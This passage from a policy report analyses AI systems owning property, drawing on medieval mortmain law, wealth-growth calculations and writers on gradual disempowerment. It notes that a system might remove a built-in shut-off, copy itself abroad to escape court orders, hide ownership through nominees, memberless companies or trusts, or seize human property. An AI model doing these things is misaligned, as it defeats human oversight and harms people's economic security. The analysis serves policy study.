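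Copying is an even greater problem, because if each copy qualified for the right, a system that made a thousand copies of itself would create a thousand claims to compute. Sekatskaya also suggests that in current models the best candidate for a mind is a single running conversation. Thousands of conversations can use one set of weights at once, and it is unclear which of them would own the weights. She expects future systems to have lasting memories and more stable identities, and she leaves the question of how to count them to public debate. Without an answer, a legislature could not work out how much compute it was promising to give away.

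### Whether AI owners would end up with everything

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has claimed that AI systems allowed to own capital would end up controlling all of it. This could happen without theft if their wealth grew faster than everyone else's. If AI systems began with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and their holdings grew by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, they would own half of all wealth after about 70 years and 90 per cent after about 103.

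The result depends on AI systems' wealth growing faster than people's. A person can buy shares in the same businesses as an AI system and earn the same return, but AI systems could also earn wages that people could not match. With no children to support and no retirement to pay for, they might save nearly everything. Even a small difference in growth rates would be enough if it lasted, and an owner that does not age could hold its property long enough for the difference to matter.

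Salib and Goldstein's work suggests one reply, that a smaller share need not make people poorer. They expect trade with AI systems to bring cures and inventions that could leave people immensely wealthy. In the example above, human wealth still grows by 3 per cent a year and is about eight times larger after 70 years. The reply is good for anything that AI systems can make cheaply. It is weaker for land and energy, where people would bid against much richer owners, and it does not cover the influence that wealth brings. The proposed ban on political spending would help limit that influence, but only while humans still controlled the institutions that enforced it.

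Assadi would reply that people can be safe with a small share, as Alaskans are. That may be so, but his argument applies only to people who own something. A wage earner with no savings would gain little from secure property rights once nobody needed to hire him.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, makes the broader argument that people could lose influence in small steps as AI systems take over economic, political and cultural roles, even if no system rebels or wants power. Companies and governments have served people tolerably well partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems fill these roles, companies and governments have less reason to consider what people want. Each step can be sensible on its own, since a firm that refuses to use AI may lose its customers to one that does. The changes also reinforce one another.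 For instance, a government that draws most of its revenue from AI businesses has less reason to listen to voters and more reason to write laws that suit those businesses.

All of this could happen even if AI systems owned nothing, so a ban on AI personhood would not prevent it. Human shareholders who leave every decision to AI managers have already given up most of their influence. But AI ownership would probably make the process harder to reverse. While people own the assets, they can dismiss the managers or sell, and a government can tax the owners without asking whether AI systems will accept it. If AI systems owned the assets, people would have to take back rights that the law had promised to protect.

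Supporters of AI property have partial answers. Salib and Goldstein would limit AI progress in some kinds of work that people still do better, and invest in human skills that AI systems found useful. They concede that people might have only years to retrain where they once had decades. Sekatskaya argues that AI systems would look after human society because they depend on it for electricity, chips and working institutions. They do at present, but she accepts that an advanced system might eventually automate all the physical work, and the dependence would then largely disappear.

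The A-corp comes closer to meeting the objection, because the profits would belong to humans, though there might be few of them. People without shares would benefit only if governments taxed the companies and passed on the money, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect governments to have less and less reason to do that.

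## How far the comparison between church and AI owners holds

The fear that AI owners would end up with everything depends partly on their never dying, and several writers had raised it before the recent proposals. In a 2011 essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Burgess asked whether artificial persons with human rights and no fixed lifespan would become "a new kind of aristocracy". Death and estate taxes limit what a human family can accumulate. Companies can last much longer, and nearly 500 have operated for more than 300 years, but the people who run them keep changing and have competing interests. An artificial person would face neither limit. Burgess found no good answer, because making such a being die at a certain age would be close to murder, and giving it full rights would leave mortal people permanently behind.

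Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, illustrates the advantage of a long life with an AI-run company that invests $1 million for 150 years. At the rate of return of the past century, it would end up with $1.6 trillion. This implies a return of about 10 per cent a year before inflation. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the money would buy what $19 billion buys today.

One response would be to make AI systems mortal. Gibson (2023), in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, considers building in a shut-off point that the system could not escape. The best argument for it is that an ageless dictator might rule forever. Gibson rejects the idea because the systems he is discussing have the same moral worth as people, and shortening their lives for our benefit would wrong them. He also accepts that a system might remove the limit, copy itself or design an ageless successor. A shut-off would also do little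 about property unless the law determined who inherited. If a system could leave its chips to a copy of itself, untaxed, its death would affect the property as little as an abbot's death affected his abbey's land.

Two legal scholars come closer to the old arguments about land. Rothenberg (2016), in *Can Siri 10.0 Buy Your Home?*, applies Thomas Jefferson's principle that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" to AI systems that might use up land indefinitely. He would let an AI system own land only as a company does, with human shareholders and directors overseeing it. Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, is concerned with the other sense of "dead hand", the control that people keep after they die. He fears that they will use AI systems to control their property and their heirs, and wants lawmakers to reconsider their relaxation of the old limits on such control.

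Burgess, Yampolskiy and Gibson do not discuss English mortmain law, so the detailed comparison with the Church below, including the calculations, is this report's own inference from the history.

### Where the two kinds of owner differ

The church and AI owners are most alike in that neither dies. When a human owner dies, tax reduces the fortune and heirs divide what is left. Suppose a fortune grows by 5 per cent a year in an economy growing by 3 per cent. Over thirty years its share of all wealth rises by 78 per cent. If two children then split it equally, each has a share about 11 per cent smaller than their parent started with. An AI system's fortune would never be divided in this way. English landowners often avoided division too, by leaving everything to the eldest son, but the lord still collected relief from the heir.

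An AI system can become obsolete even if it does not age. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi expects that older systems will eventually still own what they earned when nobody needs their work. Such a system would live on rents and dividends, much as an abbey did.

Religious houses received much of their land as gifts, and donors became less generous over time. An AI system would have to earn most of its property. Abbeys also had earnings. Land sold for about twenty times its yearly income, so an abbey that spent all its rents on land could have doubled its estate every fourteen years, but Crowland Abbey took 71 years to use up a licence to acquire land worth £20 a year. Monks spent their income on food, buildings, servants, taxes and alms, which probably limited the Church's growth at least as much as the law did. An AI system would have to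 pay for electricity and repairs, but it could reinvest everything else.

The property differs in how long it lasts. A field that an abbey received in 1200 was still a field in 1500, whereas computer chips wear out or fall behind newer ones. If chips last five years, the owner of 1,000 must buy 200 a year to keep the same number. An abbey could stay rich while idle, but an AI system whose wealth was in chips would soon lose it unless it kept earning money to replace them.

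Manufacturers can also make more chips, whereas an abbey could gain land only if someone else gave it up. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every two years, an owner who added nothing would have only about 3 per cent of its original share after ten years. The site under the chips is much more like medieval land, because it lasts, it cannot move, and only a limited number of places have a large electricity supply. A legislature that wanted to borrow from mortmain law would have more reason to restrict AI ownership of sites than of chips.

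Burgess thought that a changing staff helped to keep a company in check. Abbeys had human members who changed too, but they give his view little support, because for centuries canon law required each new abbot to keep the land. The members mattered more because the king could put pressure on them, as Henry VIII did when he got the monks of the larger houses to sign surrenders.

Nobody could sign for an AI owner in the same way. LoPucki, a legal scholar, makes a similar point in *Algorithmic Entities* about companies with no human controllers, which have nobody in charge for a government to threaten with prison or for friends and relatives to shame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an AI system that outlives its owner with a ship, which can do great harm while its owner is far away. Maritime law lets a claimant have the ship itself seized. Similarly, a court could take an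 AI system's property to pay for harm the system had caused, if the court could reach that property.

Copying has no real medieval equivalent. Patrons founded about 600 monasteries in the century after the Conquest, but somebody had to give land to each. Copying an AI system does not create wealth by itself either, because each copy also needs chips to run on, and two copies sharing 1,000 chips have 500 each. Copying instead causes problems for rules that treat every owner separately. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, points out that "one person, one vote" assumes that nobody can mass-produce persons, and a limit on property per owner depends on the same assumption.

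Henry had power over the monasteries because their land could not leave England and the monks had no army. An AI system could keep chips in several countries and copies of itself in still more. LoPucki, whom Yampolskiy quotes, imagines copies in three jurisdictions, each a separate legal person, so that a court order against one would not affect the others. Henry also did not need monks to collect his taxes or supply his army. A government that relied on AI systems for both might find it hard to enforce property law against them.

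### How fast an undying owner's share could grow

Lords worried about land that went to the Church and never came back. Suppose the Church starts with 25 per cent of the land and acquires 0.2 per cent of everyone else's land each year. If it never gives any up, everyone else's share after *t* years is 75 per cent × 0.998^*t*, and the Church has the rest. The result changes a great deal if even a little land leaves the Church.

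| Church land that leaves each year | Church's share after 100 years | After 300 years | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 per cent | 59 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 0.2 per cent | 33 per cent | 42 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 27 per cent | 28 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 0.6 per cent | 25 per cent | 25 per cent | 25 per cent |

The Church's share of land approaches a limit equal to the rate at which land comes in divided by the sum of the rates in and out. If the two rates are equal, the limit is 50 per cent, whatever share the Church started with. If 0.6 per cent of its land left each year, the Church would keep the average field for 167 years, yet its share would never rise. By comparison, about 0.5 per cent of farmland in the United Kingdom changed hands in 2024. The Church could have kept its share well below half without selling land very often.

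At the rates in the first row of the table, a Church with 25 per cent of England's land in 1086 would have had 63 per cent by 1436, but the surviving estimate for 1436 puts the Church and the Crown together at no more than 35 per cent. The estimates are rough, but an error that large is very unlikely. Growth from a quarter to a third over those 350 years would have required a net gain of only about 0.03 per cent of other people's land a year. Either the Church was acquiring much less land than the lords feared, or it was also losing land.

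An AI owner's share would grow differently, by reinvestment. Each year its share of all wealth is multiplied by one plus its rate of return, divided by one plus the economy's rate of growth. Suppose it starts with 1 per cent, spends nothing, and total wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. With a return of 5 per cent, it would own half of everything after about 200 years. With a return of 10 per cent, it would take about 60. (The earlier figure of 70 years assumed that everyone else's wealth, and not the total, grew by 3 per cent.)

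The timing matters as much as the total. In the medieval example, the Church gains 0.15 per cent of all land in the first year but 0.08 per cent in the three-hundredth, because there is less land left to acquire. The AI owner with a 10 per cent return gains less than 0.1 per cent of all wealth in its first year, but over 3 per cent a year by the time it owns half. After forty years it would have only 14 per cent, and a legislature that had waited until then to see whether there was a problem would have about twenty years left before the AI owned half.

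These returns could not last, because the owner earning 10 per cent would have everything after 70 years. Everyone else would begin to get poorer well before then. Once the owner held 30 per cent of all wealth, its 10 per cent return would take all of the economy's 3 per cent growth. At a 5 per cent return, this would happen once it held 60 per cent.

In practice, its returns would probably fall first. A very large investor runs out of good opportunities and pushes up the price of whatever it buys. As it comes close to owning everything, its wealth can grow no faster than the economy. If its investments made the economy grow faster, other people might still get richer while their share shrank. The calculation is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly a small owner could become a large one, but a poor guide to what would happen afterwards.

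### Limiting what an AI owner acquires

To see how the English remedies might work, suppose the law lets an AI system called Alder own property. Alder owns 1,000 chips worth $30 million and a data-centre site worth $20 million. After paying for electricity and replacing old chips, it earns $2.5 million a year, or 5 per cent of the property's value.

Under a ban like that of 1279, Alder would forfeit its next purchase to whoever had the right to claim it. Edward I relied on lords to enforce the ban, because they lost income from each transfer and usually knew what their tenants were doing. Alder has no lord. Its chip and electricity suppliers would know the most about its purchases, but they would lose a customer by reporting one. A legislature could let suppliers keep what they reported, and a year's replacement chips, worth $6 million, might persuade one to report. As in 1279, the state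 would need its own right to claim the property, in case Alder paid the supplier to keep quiet.

Alder could avoid a ban on buying by renting. Edward's statute covered long leases, but a modern ban would have to deal with computing power rented by the hour. It would be hard to forbid such rentals without limiting Alder to running on its own chips.

On the other hand, a ban on new purchases would be much more severe for Alder than it was for the abbeys, which kept the land they had. If chips last five years, Alder would have no working chips five years after the ban and would be left with only the site.

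Licences would be less drastic. A government agency could let Alder buy chips up to a limit, much as later kings let religious houses acquire land up to a yearly value. The agency would have to measure computing power instead of counting chips, because Alder could otherwise replace 1,000 old chips with 1,000 much faster ones. Religious houses could similarly acquire more land than their limits were meant to allow when local juries undervalued it.

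Copies of Alder could also apply for their own licences. The agency could treat them all as one applicant, but then it would have to decide how much a copy must change before it counts as a different system. The agency might also come to depend on the fees, as the Crown did. The medieval jury inquiry seems worth keeping because it required officials to ask who would lose by a transfer. For a data-centre site, the losers might be nearby households that share its electricity supply, and an inquiry would let them object.

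If the law limited what Alder could own, people might hold property for it. The Act of 1391 dealt with nominees through a test of who received the profits. If five people owned Alder's chips and spent the income as Alder directed, tax officials could apply the same test, provided they could see where the money went. The test would be harder to apply to a rich man who followed his AI adviser's recommendations, including one to buy it more chips.

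*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) considers an AI companion that manages a human partner's money, and warns that the line between managing property and owning it "can dissolve quickly in practice". A court might ask whether the human could dismiss the system and keep the property. If not, he would be a nominee rather than an owner taking advice.

Some arrangements may leave no human to question. Yampolskiy describes a method that the law professor Shawn Bayern worked out for American limited liability companies. A person sets up a company, signs an agreement binding the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then withdraws. The company could then last indefinitely with no members. A legislature could prevent this by requiring every company to have a human member, but Alder might then pay someone to be one.

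A trust is another possibility. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, thinks present law most likely allows a trust to maintain an AI companion for ever. She would impose time limits, closer oversight and resource caps on trusts like this, which serve a purpose rather than a person. In 1531–32, Parliament similarly limited new endowments for prayers to twenty years. A time limit has the advantage that nobody needs to work out who the real owner is.

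Most of these remedies would work better with a public register. Arbel and colleagues propose a scheme for companies run by AI systems in which a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with real estate. Buyers would do much of the enforcement, because anyone who failed to register a purchase would not own it. By contrast, many American states do not require limited liability companies to disclose their owners.

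Alder could still register its property in a human's name or through a foreign company. LoPucki says a company can be set up in as little as an hour for $70, and warns that a legal identity would let an algorithm hide what it was while it traded and grew rich. An AI owner would have more reason to hide if it expected the government to misuse the register, as happened to the monasteries with the tax survey of 1535.

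### Charging for property or taking it back

Under a rule like that of 1891, Alder would have to sell the data-centre site within a year but could keep the $20 million. If it failed to sell the site, an official would sell it for Alder. The sale would return a scarce site to other owners without making Alder poorer, so the rule would help with a shortage of sites but not with a concentration of wealth.

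Alder might sell the site to a company run by its own copy. Or it might sell to a pension fund and lease the site back for 99 years, which would leave it in much the same position as before. It could also ask for the exception Parliament made for land a charity needed to occupy, on the grounds that its chips occupy the site.

A yearly duty would take some of Alder's wealth without forcing it to sell anything. At the 1885 rate of 5 per cent of income, Alder would pay $125,000 a year. The tax authority would collect the money and could compare Alder's declared income with its electricity use. Such a low rate would do little to slow Alder's growth. An owner that started with 1 per cent of all wealth and earned 5 per cent a year would need 232 years to reach half, instead of 203 without the duty.

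To stop the owner's share from growing at all, the duty would have to take 40 per cent of the owner's income, or 70 per cent if the owner earned 10 per cent a year. For a human family earning 5 per cent, a death duty of 44 per cent every thirty years would have the same effect. People have paid comparably high rates on large estates, but the duty of 1885 was too light to show how such rates would work on owners that never die.

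An advantage of a flat-rate duty is that Alder could not reduce it by copying itself, because ten owners with 100 chips each would pay the same in total as one owner with 1,000. Yampolskiy thinks that clever AI systems would easily get round a cap on wealth, and he is probably right if the cap applies to each owner separately, but his objection is much weaker against a flat-rate duty. The duty could also avoid Burgess's dilemma, because a government could collect what an owner's death would have brought in without killing the owner.

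Alder could still try to reduce its tax bill by moving income abroad or by claiming that additional chips were a necessary expense. If the legislature copied the exemptions of 1885, Alder might also take up educational work to qualify for one.

The police, and perhaps the army, would carry out a confiscation with help from the people who maintain the data centre. They could quickly take the chips and the site, but not copies of Alder in other countries or money it had already moved. A legislature could cancel recent transfers, as Parliament did in 1536, but a foreign court might not cooperate.

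In the United States, the Constitution also forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Henry VIII had no such rule to follow and did not pay the abbeys for their land. If the rule protected Alder, the government would get the chips and the site, and Alder would get $50 million, which it could use to buy more. Rothenberg concludes that the government's power to take property would not be enough to control an AI landowner, partly because of the legal limits on that power.

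### Whether confiscation frightens other owners

The main evidence for Guive Assadi's claim that AI owners would hesitate to seize human property is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. In the AXRP interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation cannot explain all of these declines. The Bolsheviks also tried to abolish most private ownership, which threatened almost everyone who owned anything.

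The Dissolution of the monasteries, which Assadi's essay does not mention, is a better test of what happens when a ruler takes everything from one kind of owner. Land prices hardly fell, although if Assadi's argument applied generally, other landowners should have feared for their own estates and become reluctant to buy. Henry VIII was selling the confiscated estates to the gentry with good title, so many of the people who might have worried about their own property had a chance to profit.

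The confiscation spread mainly to owners who resembled the first victims, from the smaller monasteries to the great ones and then to the chantries. Few donors gave land to the Church in the 1550s. Assadi is therefore probably right that confiscation frightens some owners, but in Tudor England landowners in general were not afraid. Tenants may have been more alarmed than landowners, since fear of new landlords probably contributed to the northern rising of 1536.

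Assadi's argument therefore depends on whether AI systems would see themselves as the next victims or as the buyers. In the interview he suggests that the weaker systems would expect to become obsolete and then live on their savings, as humans would already be doing, so a rule that useless owners lose their property would threaten them too. This is plausible, but the great monasteries were in the same position in 1536 and did not prevent the closure of the smaller ones. Stronger systems could also offer the weaker ones a share of the proceeds, as Henry did with the gentry.

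The interviewer, Daniel Filan, also objected that even if confiscation is irrational for every AI system, each might have a small chance of attempting it, perhaps 0.5 per cent, and one attempt could make others more likely. With 100 systems acting independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be 39 per cent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" but replied that the other systems might stop an attempt, since they would all have property to protect.

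He also accepts that taking part of a group's property can make economic sense. His example is Jefferson's plan to press Native Americans to give up most of their land in return for farming tools and secure borders around the rest. AI systems could similarly take most of what humans own without causing the general collapse that Assadi thinks would deter them from taking everything. He estimates the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

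A government that confiscated Alder's property would face the same problem from the other side. Human owners might not object, especially if they could buy the chips. Other AI owners would have good reason to think they were next, and some might be able to resist. The government could promise to stop at Alder, but the other AI owners might not believe it. Parliament praised the great monasteries in 1536, but this did not protect them from being dissolved later.
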